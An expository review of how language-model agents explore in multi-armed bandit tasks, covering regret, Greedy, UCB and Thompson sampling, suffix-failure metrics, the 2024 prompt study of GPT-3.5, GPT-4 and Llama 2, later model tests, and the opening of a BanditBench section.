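# Exploration by language-model agents in bandit tasks: failures and fixes

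## Bandit tasks and how a failure to explore is measured

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, without knowing the average reward of each. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler can find out what a machine pays only by playing it. Medical trials were an early motivation. In a trial, the arms are treatments, and continuing to test the worse one means giving it to more patients. Websites now treat headlines and adverts as arms and clicks as rewards. Researchers have also tested language models on bandit tasks, giving them a written record of past choices and rewards. The first such tests, in 2022 and 2023, used simple tasks. In longer and harder tasks from 2024 onwards, many of the models settled too early on a poor arm.

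### The task and the score

The basic bandit task is the stochastic bandit, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) defines with K arms and T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round the agent picks, or "pulls", one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's distribution, which stays the same throughout. The agent observes only this reward, not the rewards the other arms would have given. In the simplest case, the Bernoulli bandit, each arm's reward is 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, so this probability is also the arm's mean reward. In a contextual bandit, the agent also receives information before each choice, such as a description of a user, and the best arm depends on it.

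Two quantities describe how hard a task is and how well an agent does. The gap is the difference in mean reward between the best arm and the second best. Regret is the expected reward that the agent loses by not pulling the best arm in every round:

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the mean reward of the best arm and $\mu(a_t)$ is the mean reward of the arm pulled in round $t$. Because the formula uses means rather than the rewards received, a lucky draw from a bad arm does not reduce regret. Regret is sublinear if the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, which means that the agent's choices become, on average, as good as the best arm. An agent with linear regret keeps losing a constant amount per round.

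Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, explain that an agent sometimes needs to pull an arm that looks worse than another because it sees only the reward of the arm it pulls. If it saw the rewards of all arms in every round, every estimate would improve regardless of what it chose, and it could simply pick the arm with the highest average. In a bandit, an estimate improves only when the agent pulls that arm, so an arm that starts with bad luck keeps its low average for as long as the agent avoids it. Pulling such an arm again sacrifices reward now but may correct the mistake, and a good rule has to decide how often to make that trade.

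### How Greedy fails

The simplest rule, greedy, pulls each arm once. After that, it never explores and always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) uses a task with five arms and 100 rounds. Each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a 1 is 0.6 for the best arm and 0.4 for each of the other four, so the gap is 0.2. Greedy pulls each arm once in the first five rounds. In those rounds, the best arm gives 0 with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other arms gives 1 with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87. The draws are independent, so both happen in 0.4 × 0.87 ≈ 0.35 of episodes.

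In those episodes the best arm has an average of 0, and only another pull could change that. The average of the weaker arm that succeeded may fall towards 0.4, but its one success keeps it above 0, so greedy never returns to the best arm, however long the episode lasts. Over 100 rounds, it pulls a weaker arm 99 times and loses 0.2 each time, for a regret of 19.8. Across all episodes, expected regret grows linearly, by at least 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07 per round.

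The 35% is a lower bound, because Greedy can fail in other ways. Sometimes all five arms return 0 on their first pull, and Greedy then stays permanently with whichever arm first returns a 1. The best arm can also return a 1 followed by two 0s, which lowers its average to one third, and an arm with a true mean of 0.4 can stay above that indefinitely. Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated 1,000 episodes, and in 48% of them Greedy never pulled the best arm in the second half of the episode.

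More opening pulls do not remove the problem. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) gave the first general results on Greedy's failure in *Bandit Social Learning*, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite them for the point that failures occur for any number n of opening pulls per arm, with a probability of at least order 1/√n. Greedy does succeed in some tasks. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) covers tasks in which the agent knows beforehand how the arms' means relate to each other, for example that two means add up to a known value. It proves that Greedy reaches sublinear regret in these tasks only when the structure makes the task so easy that any reasonable algorithm would. Greedy can also do well in some contextual bandits with linear rewards, and Bayati and colleagues (2020) found sublinear (though not optimal) regret when there are very many arms, in *The Unreasonable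 Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*. In an ordinary bandit with a handful of unrelated arms, Greedy typically has some chance of failing permanently, according to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026).

### Rules that go back

Epsilon-greedy pulls an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise does what Greedy would do. With ε = 0.1 and five arms, an abandoned best arm gets a random pull about twice in 100 rounds, which is enough in the long run to correct its low average. But if ε stays constant, regret is again linear, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *When Greedy Wins*. In the five-arm task, the random pulls add 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016 to regret per round on average. Slivkins shows that shrinking ε in proportion to $t^{-1/3}$ reduces regret to order $T^{2/3}$ (ignoring the number of arms and logarithmic factors).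 This is sublinear but still wasteful, because the random pulls go to arms that look bad as often as to promising ones.

UCB, for upper confidence bound, directs exploration to the arms about which the agent knows least. It pulls each arm once, and then in each round t pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$Q_t(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}}$$

where $Q_t(a)$ is the arm's average so far, $N_t(a)$ its number of pulls, and C a constant that sets how strongly the rule explores. The second term is a bonus. It shrinks as the agent pulls the arm and grows slowly while the agent ignores it.

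In the five-arm task, Greedy can get stuck on a weak arm. For example, after 12 rounds, one weak arm might have given a reward in 4 of its 8 pulls, while the other four arms, including the best one, have each been pulled once and given 0. Greedy compares 0.50 with 0 and keeps pulling the weak arm. UCB with C = 0.5, the setting Chen and colleagues use, scores the weak arm 0.50 + 0.28 = 0.78 and each of the other four 0 + 0.80 = 0.80, so it tries one of the four.

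To prove that UCB works, suppose that every arm's average lies within its bonus of the true mean, which holds with high probability if the bonus is wide enough. Then the upper bound of the best arm is at least $\mu^*$. The arm that UCB pulls has an upper bound at least as high, and its true mean can lie below that bound by at most twice its bonus. An arm that UCB has pulled many times has a small bonus, so it cannot be much worse than the best. With the bonus in Slivkins's version, $\sqrt{2\log T/N}$, a bad arm with gap Δ gets at most about $8\log T/\Delta^2$ pulls. Summed over the arms, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, and no algorithm can improve on the order of $\sqrt{KT}$ in the worst case. For a fixed task, regret grows only with the logarithm of T. These bounds are informative only over long horizons. For a gap of 0.2 and 100 rounds, the limit is 921 pulls per bad arm,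 about nine times the length of the episode, so experimenters instead compare a language model with simulated runs of UCB.

Thompson sampling explores randomly, in proportion to its uncertainty. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. For rewards of 0 and 1, the usual prior makes every mean between 0 and 1 equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the distribution for an arm's mean is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), which narrows around the observed average as pulls accumulate. In the episode above, the best arm's distribution is still wide after its single failure, so a draw from it exceeds a draw from the leader's distribution 27% of the time. With this prior, Thompson sampling has regret of the same order as UCB.

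### Why average reward does not expose the failure

Average reward over 100 rounds is too noisy to compare a language model with these rules. A reward of 0 or 1 with a mean near one half has a standard deviation of about 0.5. The average of 100 such rewards therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the average over ten episodes has a standard error of about 0.016. In the simulations by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the median rewards of Thompson sampling and Greedy differed by only 0.014 per round. Telling two such rules apart by two standard errors takes roughly 100 episodes for each, or 10,000 model calls for every prompt, and the difference between lucky and unlucky episodes would raise that number further. The experimenters could afford only 10 or 20 episodes per prompt.

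The difference is small because exploration reduces reward most at the start. UCB and Thompson sampling use much of the first 100 rounds to check weaker arms, while Greedy collects full reward in the episodes where its early estimates correctly identify the best arm. On an easier task with four arms and a gap of 0.5, Greedy had the highest median reward of the three, although it abandoned the best arm in 19% of its episodes and the other two rules never did. Chen and colleagues report the same pattern over 300 rounds with normally distributed rewards. Greedy averaged 1.01 per round and Thompson sampling 1.00, yet Greedy had abandoned the best arm by the end of a quarter of its episodes and Thompson sampling in none. A much longer horizon would reveal the loss from abandoning the best arm, but few experiments can run that many model calls.

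### What experiments count instead

Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked for statistics that reveal a lasting failure within a short episode. Their main statistic, the suffix failure frequency, is the share of episodes with a suffix failure, meaning that the agent never pulls the best arm from round t to the end. Usually t is half the horizon. An agent that has stopped pulling the best arm gets no new evidence about that arm, so more rounds are unlikely to help.

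A low suffix failure frequency does not prove that an agent explores well. An agent that pulls arms at random will almost always pass, since the chance that 50 random pulls miss the best of five arms is about 1 in 70,000. An agent also passes if it pulls the best arm just once in the second half, even by accident. With only ten episodes, the measure is imprecise, since zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. When two arms have almost the same mean, an agent that drops the better one loses very little reward but still registers a failure.

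A second statistic detects uniform-like failure, in which the agent never narrows down its choices. It is the share of rounds in each episode that went to the least-pulled arm, averaged over episodes and multiplied by K, the number of arms. It equals 1 if the agent pulls all arms equally often and 0 if it always leaves some arm untried. A low value is ambiguous because it doesn't distinguish an agent that has rightly settled on the best arm from one that has wrongly settled on another. A high value early in an episode is not a problem, but a value that stays high while those of UCB and Thompson sampling fall is a sign of uniform-like failure.

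The third statistic is the share of rounds in which the agent made a greedy choice, meaning it pulled an arm with the highest average reward so far. The table below shows how the simulated rules score on the five-arm task. Reward is scaled so that 0 is the expected reward of always pulling a weaker arm and 1 is the expected reward of always pulling the best arm.

| Rule | Median reward | Suffix failures, second half | Least-pulled share × K | Greedy choices |
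|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |

A high share of greedy choices is weak evidence of failure, because every good rule eventually exploits what it has learned. In the 300-round runs of Chen and colleagues, UCB chose greedily in 95.4% of rounds and Greedy in 98.3%, but UCB never chose the best arm in the second half of 4.7% of its episodes, compared with 25% for Greedy. A few well-placed exploratory pulls make that difference, and the share of greedy choices does not show where they occurred. The share also depends on the history the agent is given. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave UCB 30-round histories produced by different rules, its share of greedy choices in the next round ranged from 55% to 84%.

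Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measure exploration by action coverage, the share of arms that the agent has pulled at least once by a given round. This is the most direct test for an agent that never tries some of the arms, which matters with 10 or 20 arms. Coverage does not measure what the agent does after it first pulls each arm. Greedy, for example, reaches full coverage after five rounds of the five-arm task but still fails in almost half of its episodes.

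All of these statistics require knowing which arm is best, except the share of greedy choices and the two that only count pulls. The experimenter knows the best arm because they built the task, but someone observing an agent in real use usually would not.

### Turning a language model into a bandit agent

A language model produces text, so a small program has to turn its answers into arm choices. In the setup of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the prompt first describes a room with five buttons of different colours, each with a fixed but unknown chance of a reward. It also states the number of rounds and the goal of collecting as much reward as possible. The prompt then gives either a raw or a summarized history. A raw history lists every past choice and its reward in order, for example blue with reward 1, then green with reward 0. A summarized history gives each button's number of presses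 and average reward, which the program computes. The prompt ends by asking for the next choice in a fixed format.

The model chooses a button, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. The program extracts the colour from the answer, draws a reward from that button's distribution, adds the result to the history, and sends the model a new prompt. An episode of 100 rounds takes 100 calls to the model. Some prompts instead ask for a probability for each button, and the program picks a button at random using those probabilities. The temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, can also add randomness to the choice. At temperature 0 the model is meant to give the same answer to the same prompt, so any exploration has to come from how it responds to the history.

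The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, do not change during an episode, so it learns about the buttons only from the prompt. This is called in-context exploration. The next episode starts with an empty history, so the model has to begin again. Its implicit policy is the rule that maps histories to its actual choices, whether or not the model can state that rule.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and with them its implicit policy. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example outputs, such as the choices that UCB made on many different bandits. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model makes its own choices, and training makes those that led to more reward more likely. For example, Chen and colleagues had their models play 64 new bandits for 50 rounds each before every weight update. Because the best arm differs between bandits, the model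 cannot succeed by memorizing one arm, but training can teach it a way of searching. To test this, the experimenters freeze the weights again and run the same loop on bandits that the model has not seen.

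## The 2024 test of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2: one prompt out of many worked

The easiest way to make a language model explore would be to find the right prompt. Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for one using three models from 2023: the June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a compressed 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which they ran on their own hardware. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with one prompt. All three models are now old, and the results matter mainly because later experiments start from them.

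### The prompts and the runs

The researchers built each prompt from five choices with two options each:

- The model either presses coloured buttons or picks adverts for visitors to a website. Recommendation systems often use bandit algorithms, so the adverts might lead the model to draw on what it has learned about them.
- The framing is either neutral or contains a hint to explore. With the buttons, the hint is only that the model is "a bandit algorithm". With the adverts, the prompt states outright that a good strategy balances exploration and exploitation.
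- The history is either raw or summarized. A summary spares the model the arithmetic of averaging dozens of rewards.
- The model either names one arm or gives a probability for every arm. Probabilities might help a model that can work out how to randomize but cannot make a random draw itself.
- The model either answers at once or writes a chain of thought first.

This gives 2⁵ = 32 prompts. The basic prompt uses the buttons, the neutral framing and the raw history, and asks for one arm without reasoning. The researchers paired the prompts that ask for one arm with temperatures 0 and 1. They used only temperature 0 for the prompts that ask for probabilities, because the program's draw is already random. This makes 48 combinations of prompt and temperature.

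GPT-4 did not reliably write out its reasoning when the instruction to think step by step appeared only at the start of the prompt. The researchers therefore added a version for GPT-4, which they call reinforced chain of thought, that repeats the instruction at the end, after the history.

The main task, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the hard instance, has five arms and a gap of 0.2. The previous section used it to show how Greedy fails. Their easy instance has four arms and a gap of 0.5. Most episodes lasted 100 rounds. GPT-3.5 played 20 episodes with each of its 48 combinations, which took about 200,000 queries. GPT-4 was slower and cost roughly ten times as much per query, so the researchers chose ten combinations for the hard instance with buttons and ran ten episodes of each. They added three episodes per combination for the adverts and the easy instance, and some longer runs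 of 200 and 500 rounds. The GPT-4 runs took about 50,000 queries in total. Llama 2 played only the hard instance, with ten episodes for each of 32 combinations.

Later papers often simplify this result. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) describes it as one success among 32 prompt designs. But GPT-4, the only model that succeeded, was not tested on most of the 32. It succeeded with one of the ten combinations that the researchers had picked as representative.

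### How GPT-4 failed

The table shows the ten GPT-4 combinations on the hard instance with buttons. Reward is on the same scale as in the earlier table, where UCB had a median reward of 0.55 and suffix failures in 2% of episodes, and Thompson sampling had a median reward of 0.47 and suffix failures in 1%.

| Framing, history and answer | Median reward | Suffix failures, second half | Least-pulled share × K | Greedy choices |
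|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, raw, one arm (basic) | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| Basic at temperature 1 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.04 | 46% |
| Neutral, raw, probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| Neutral, raw, chain of thought | 0.35 | 50% | 0.09 | 78% |
| Neutral, summary, one arm | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| Hint, raw, one arm | 0.45 | 70% | 0.05 | 59% |
| Hint, summary, chain of thought | 0.68 | 30% | 0.09 | 93% |
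| The same at temperature 1 | 0.28 | 20% | 0.19 | 88% |
| Hint, summary, chain of thought, probabilities | 0.37 | 0% | 0.49 | 49% |
| Hint, summary, reinforced chain of thought | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 never pulled the best arm in the second half of five of its ten episodes. Its median reward was still higher than UCB's, because the episodes fell into two groups. In some, GPT-4 found the best arm early and pulled it almost every time, while in the others it hardly pulled that arm. Over 100 rounds, the successful episodes masked the lost reward in the others, so the researchers ran the basic prompt again for 20 episodes of 500 rounds each. The extra 400 rounds did not help GPT-4 recover. More than 60% of these episodes had suffix failures, and its reward fell well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

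Changing one thing at a time did not solve the problem. A chain of thought alone left the failure rate at 50%, a summary alone gave 60%, and the hint alone gave 70%. Each rate comes from ten episodes, which is too few to show that the summary or the hint increased the failure rate.

The summary did change how GPT-4 chose. When it was given each arm's average and had to answer without being allowed to reason first, it picked the arm with the highest average in 99% of rounds. Its suffix failures and its score for the least-pulled arm were also similar to Greedy's. With the raw history, it made greedy choices in only about half of the rounds. It tended to stay with one arm for several rounds in a row, and in many of those rounds that arm cannot have had the highest average.

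Asking for probabilities removed the suffix failures but produced uniform-like failures. With the hint, the summary and a chain of thought, even the least-pulled arm got about 10 of the 100 pulls. The researchers tested two of the prompts that ask for probabilities, one with the raw history and one with a summary, over 200 rounds and 20 episodes. The least-pulled arm's share of pulls did not fall during the episodes, whereas it did fall for UCB and Thompson sampling, and GPT-4 earned clearly less reward than either algorithm. It kept assigning probability to arms that had done poorly in its own history, so the program kept drawing them.

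On the easy instance with buttons, GPT-4 had no suffix failures in any of the nine combinations that the researchers tested, although the prompts asking for probabilities again earned little (about 0.57, against about 0.9 for most of the others). Greedy also does well on this task, and GPT-4 mostly chose greedily there. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that an earlier benchmark, SmartPlay, had found GPT-4 good at bandits because its task was similarly easy, with two arms and a gap of 0.6. When the story was about adverts instead of buttons, failures returned in five of the nine combinations even on the easy instance, but each of these had only three episodes.

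### GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

GPT-3.5 did worse. On the hard instance with buttons, only two of its 24 combinations avoided suffix failures, and both used raw history, no reasoning and temperature 1. In both, GPT-3.5 spread its pulls widely, with scores for the least-pulled arm of 0.41 and 0.66, and collected less reward than Greedy. In several others, it had suffix failures in 85% of episodes. Greedy fails in only 48% because it tries every arm once. An agent that picks one of the five arms at random and never switches would fail in 80%, so GPT-3.5 was settling on an arm before it had tried the alternatives.

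GPT-3.5 had a failure rate of 85% and chose greedily in every round when given the hint, the summary and a chain of thought, the combination that worked for GPT-4. It was not reminded to write out its reasoning but did so anyway, so the missing reminder does not explain the difference. GPT-4's success therefore depended on some ability of its own as well as on the prompt.

On the hard instance, GPT-3.5 scored identically with all eight adverts prompts that asked for probabilities: it had suffix failures in 70% of episodes, left at least one advert unshown, and always chose greedily. The most likely explanation is that it put all its weight on the same advert from the start, whatever the rest of the prompt contained. With the buttons prompts, Llama 2 had suffix failures in at least half of its episodes for every combination, and in every episode for some combinations.

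### The prompt that worked

The successful prompt describes GPT-4 as a bandit algorithm in a room with five buttons, and its summary explicitly marks any button that has not been pressed. The instruction to think step by step appears before and after this summary. At temperature 0, GPT-4 had no suffix failures in ten episodes and scored close to Thompson sampling.

The researchers then ran this prompt for 200 rounds and 40 episodes. To find out how much the summary mattered, they also ran an otherwise identical prompt that gave the raw history instead.

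| Agent, 200 rounds | Median reward | Suffix failures, second half | Least-pulled share × K | Greedy choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, summarized history | 0.54 | 3% | 0.29 | 68% |
| GPT-4, raw history | 0.65 | 12% | 0.11 | 75% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.59 | 0% | 0.23 | 66% |
| UCB | 0.70 | 2% | 0.12 | 81% |
| Greedy | 0.60 | 47% | 0.03 | 100% |

GPT-4 earned less reward with the summary than with the raw history, and even less than Greedy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues still call the summary prompt the success because they judge by whether GPT-4 would find the best arm if the episode went on. In almost every episode with the summary, the share of pulls going to the best arm rose slowly towards 1, as it does for Thompson sampling. With the raw history, the share rose faster in most episodes, as it does for UCB, but in some it sank towards 0.

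The median hides those bad episodes. An agent that permanently stops choosing the best arm in 12% of episodes and finds it in the rest will eventually have a median reward close to the maximum, while its average stays about 12% short. Greedy even has a slightly higher median than Thompson sampling. The raw history's lead is also uncertain. The randomness of the rewards alone gives each median a standard error of roughly 0.035, so the difference of 0.11 is about twice its own standard error, and less than that once the variation between lucky and unlucky episodes is included.

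The reasoning is sound if the slow rise would have continued, and the counts for the least-pulled arm suggest that it would. GPT-4 had pulled that arm about 7 times on average after 100 rounds, and about 12 times in the separate runs of 200 rounds. The count would have doubled if GPT-4 had never narrowed its choices. For Thompson sampling, it rose from about 6 to 9, and for UCB it was only about 5 after 200 rounds. GPT-4 was therefore narrowing its choices, but more slowly than Thompson sampling and much more slowly than UCB. Over 200 rounds, narrowing this slowly reduces reward, which is another reason for the low median.

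### How much the runs can prove

The comparison between prompts is the weakest part of the claim. At 200 rounds, the failure rates of 3% and 12% correspond to one and five failures, each out of 40 episodes. If the type of history made no difference and the six failures fell at random among the 80 episodes, a split at least this unfavourable to the raw history would occur about one time in ten. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the summary helps, but it is inconclusive.

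The comparison with the standard rules is firmer. If GPT-4 with the raw history failed as rarely as UCB, in 2% of episodes, it would have about a 0.1% chance of failing in five or more of 40. So it explores less reliably than UCB, but far more reliably than Greedy, which would have failed in about 19 of the 40. With the summary, GPT-4 failed in one episode of 40, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%.

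The evidence for the reminder is equally thin. The same prompt had three suffix failures in ten episodes without it and none in ten with it. Even if the reminder had no effect, all three failures would land in the ten episodes without it about one time in ten. The drop in the share of greedy choices, from 93% to 69% with the reminder, is stronger evidence. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4 often skipped its reasoning without the reminder and chose the button with the highest average in the summary. If so, writing out its reasoning would have led it to try other buttons, while the summary would have prevented arithmetic mistakes.

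These runs don't show whether the hint was necessary, because the researchers did not test GPT-4 on the same prompt without it (a neutral framing, a summary and reinforced chain of thought). They also did not try the successful combination with the adverts. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested wording separately, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5. One prompt told the models to maximize reward "by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success", and the other told them to maximize it by finding out which arm that is. Telling the models to find out lowered regret significantly, and GPT-4 with this wording did best. With the vaguer first prompt, the models often committed early to a poor arm.

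In those tests, each arm's chance of success was a random number between 0 and 1, so many tasks had large gaps. When Sasso and colleagues fixed the gap in a task with two arms, GPT-4 kept up with UCB and Thompson sampling at gaps of 0.4 and 0.6 but struggled at 0.2. A hint can evidently help, but it does not solve the hard case by itself. This fits the 2024 test, where GPT-4 with only the hint had a 70% failure rate.

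A summary is also easier to provide in this task than in most others. With five buttons, a good rule needs only ten numbers. In a contextual bandit with many contexts, an agent may see each pairing of context and arm only once or twice, so a table of averages is about as long as the raw history. Krishnamurthy and colleagues interpret their success as a sign that GPT-4 could explore if someone prepared the data well, but they caution that preparing the data may be the hard part of a realistic problem. A wider benchmark later tested summaries on many more bandit tasks, including contextual ones.

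Summaries can hurt performance when the order of events matters. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a task with two options and showed it the losses of both after every round. The losses alternated between the options at first, and from some round onwards one option was always bad. GPT-4 picked up the pattern and did better than standard algorithms when it saw the raw history, but it did much worse than they did when it saw only the total loss for each option, because the totals don't show the pattern. In an ordinary bandit, the order of the rewards carries no information, so a summary loses nothing useful.

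### The single-round test

An obvious explanation for the suffix failures is that the models are too greedy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this by looking at single decisions. They used random choices, UCB and Thompson sampling to generate 50 histories each, all 30 rounds long and on the hard instance. They then had GPT-3.5, UCB and Thompson sampling each make the next choice for every history. For each agent, they counted how often it picked an arm with the highest average reward so far and how often it picked one with the fewest pulls.

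The first figure in each table cell is the share of greedy choices, and the second is the share of choices that went to a least-pulled arm. A choice can count toward both figures, because the greedy arm can also be a least-pulled arm.

| Agent | Random histories | UCB histories | Thompson sampling histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 84%, 46% | 66%, 9% | 55%, 26% |
| Thompson sampling | 60%, 30% | 54%, 12% | 53%, 12% |
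| GPT-3.5, basic prompt | 34%, 30% | 36%, 30% | 50%, 24% |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought added | 50%, 12% | 84%, 0% | 58%, 4% |
| GPT-3.5, summary added | 82%, 28% | 94%, 0% | 84%, 0% |
| GPT-3.5, hint added | 20%, 60% | 18%, 38% | 22%, 38% |

UCB follows a fixed formula, but it looked greedy after random histories and much less so after histories from Thompson sampling. After 30 random choices, each arm has about six pulls, so the bonuses are nearly equal and UCB mostly picks the arm with the highest average. After 30 rounds of UCB's own choices, the leading arm has many pulls and a small bonus, while the others have lower averages and larger bonuses. The sums of average and bonus are then close, so UCB can easily pick an arm other than the leading one.

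The test shows that there is no single normal rate of greedy choices against which to judge a model too greedy. During a real episode, the model also faces histories produced by its own choices. These may look unlike anything that UCB or random choice would generate, for example 28 presses of one button and one each of two others. A model could choose sensibly after UCB's histories and still be unable to break the pattern in its own.

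The researchers concluded that GPT-3.5 was probably too greedy with the summary and too uniform with the hint. They judged its choices with the basic prompt and the chain of thought to be within the range of the two standard rules, although in full episodes it stopped choosing the best arm in 50% and 80% of cases, respectively. That judgement is generous for the basic prompt, because GPT-3.5 made fewer greedy choices with it than both rules did on all three kinds of history. This strengthens the case against greed as the general explanation, since GPT-3.5 often passed over the leading arm with this prompt and still stopped choosing the best one.

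The researchers did not run the single-round test on GPT-4, but its full episodes showed a similar pattern. With the basic prompt, it chose greedily in 52% of rounds, less often than UCB (76%) or Thompson sampling (62%), yet it failed in half of its episodes. An agent can make many non-greedy choices and still learn little if it spends them on arms whose value it already knows.

### Later runs on newer models

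Park and colleagues ran the closest repeat of the 2024 test, using GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o on the hard instance for 100 rounds. They prompted the models for a chain of thought and a probability for each arm, and they reweighted the outcomes in the history. The program divides each outcome by the probability with which the model had chosen that arm, and enters 0 for the arms it did not choose. An outcome of 1 from an arm chosen with probability 0.2 appears as 5. Since the model would pull that arm in only a fifth of such rounds, the entries are right on average, and the sums for different arms can be compared even if the model has pulled some arms more often than others.

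Krishnamurthy and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that, with this history, both models earned high rewards, had no suffix failures and narrowed down their choices. Without the reweighting, GPT-4 chose too uniformly and GPT-4o had suffix failures. So the summary is not the only thing that works, and asking for probabilities does not always lead to uniform choices. In both successful cases, a program outside the model processed the history first.

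Without such help, some newer models have done no better. Gurjar and colleagues tested Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a bandit with the same gap of 0.2 and 500 rounds. It had suffix failures in 90% of 20 episodes at temperature 0 and in 85% at temperature 1, while Greedy had them in 46.5%. At temperature 0 it pulled the best arm in exactly 10% of rounds. The simplest pattern that fits both temperature-0 figures is that it pulled a single arm throughout each episode, and that arm was the best one in two of the 20 episodes. Gurjar and colleagues propose fixing this by changing how a program samples the model's actions.

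*TextBandit* (2025) compared four other small models and reports that Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had lower regret than the larger Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Most of its advantage came from the task with two arms, and with three or five arms it did about as well as the rest. The division into lucky and unlucky episodes appeared again in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), where language-model agents chose 50 times between two partners, one better than the other. Across 30 episodes, each model tended to stay with one partner almost throughout, often the worse one.

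Recent models have improved most clearly at reading a raw history. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) showed models a list of past rewards for five arms and asked for the arm with the highest average. The task requires no exploration and has a correct answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got it wrong, and more often with longer histories or closer averages. GPT-5-nano did well and GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. Harris and Slivkins see the older models' errors on this task as part of the reason they failed with raw histories in 2024.

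It can only be part of the reason. An agent that always identifies the highest average and acts on it is following the Greedy algorithm, which loses the best arm in 48% of episodes on the hard instance. GPT-4 with a summary and no reasoning behaved much like that agent, and it failed in six episodes out of ten. GPT-5-mini's perfect score suggests that a current model may no longer need the summary. However, a task with one decision and a known right answer cannot test whether the model would go back to a button that started poorly.

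Experiments on models that reason at length before answering give indirect evidence on that question. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared three such models (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1) with ordinary models from the same companies. They fitted a statistical model to the choices to separate random exploration from directed exploration, in which the agent favours options because it knows little about them. In a task with two arms and ten rounds, reasoning raised directed exploration to about the human level. Reasoning also raised directed exploration and lowered regret in a second task with four arms whose mean rewards drifted over 300 rounds, but people still explored more effectively there.

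The two-armed task is much easier than the 2024 one. Zhang and colleagues drew the two means at random from a wide range, so the typical gap is about three times the standard deviation of a single reward. On the 2024 test's hard instance, the gap is only 0.4 times the standard deviation, so telling two arms apart takes roughly fifty times as many pulls. An agent can do well in ten rounds of the two-armed task without ever returning to an arm that started badly.

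A further experiment, in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), separates gathering evidence from interpreting it. Four buttons light up red or green. One turns red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, earning nothing, and then names the biased one. Across eight models tested with low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning cut the losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the losses from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. Some models with extended reasoning interpreted the evidence at least as well as people, but all of them were worse than people at choosing which buttons to press.

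With little reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost without regard to what it had seen. The button it pressed had on average about a 25% probability of being the biased one, the same as a blind guess. With extended reasoning, the figure rose to 61% in games of 15 rounds. This weakness differs from a suffix failure. In the task of Guiomar and colleagues, the best strategy is always to press the button that currently looks most likely to be biased, so a model loses when it presses a different one. The models of 2023 mostly lost in bandit tasks because they didn't go back to a button that had done badly.

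None of these later experiments repeats the whole 2024 design on a leading model of 2025 or 2026. Cost is one obstacle, since a reasoning model may write thousands of words in every round. Harris and Slivkins already found GPT-5.2 too expensive and GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano too slow for their larger experiments on single decisions in contextual bandits, so they went back to the GPT-4 family.

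## The BanditBench experiments: supplying statistics, UCB terms or expert examples

GPT-4 succeeded in the 2024 test with only one prompt on one task, and a program outside the model had computed the averages in that prompt. *EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such help improves other models' performance on a wider set of tasks, called BanditBench. It tested four aids: a summary of the history, precomputed values for the two terms of the UCB formula, examples of UCB's choices in the prompt, and fine-tuning on those choices. The aids raised the larger models' scores considerably, but no model matched UCB.

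### The tasks and the models

BanditBench has 16 ordinary bandit tasks, one for each combination of four choices with two options each. Each task has 5 or 20 arms, which are either videos with meaningless names, such as "Video AA", or clothes with descriptive ones, such as "Supreme Sylvan Sandals". Rewards are either binary (0 or 1) or normally distributed, and each task is either easy or hard. With binary rewards, the gap is 0.5 in the easy tasks and 0.2 in the hard ones, so the hard tasks with five arms have the same reward probabilities as the hard instance of Krishnamurthy and colleagues.

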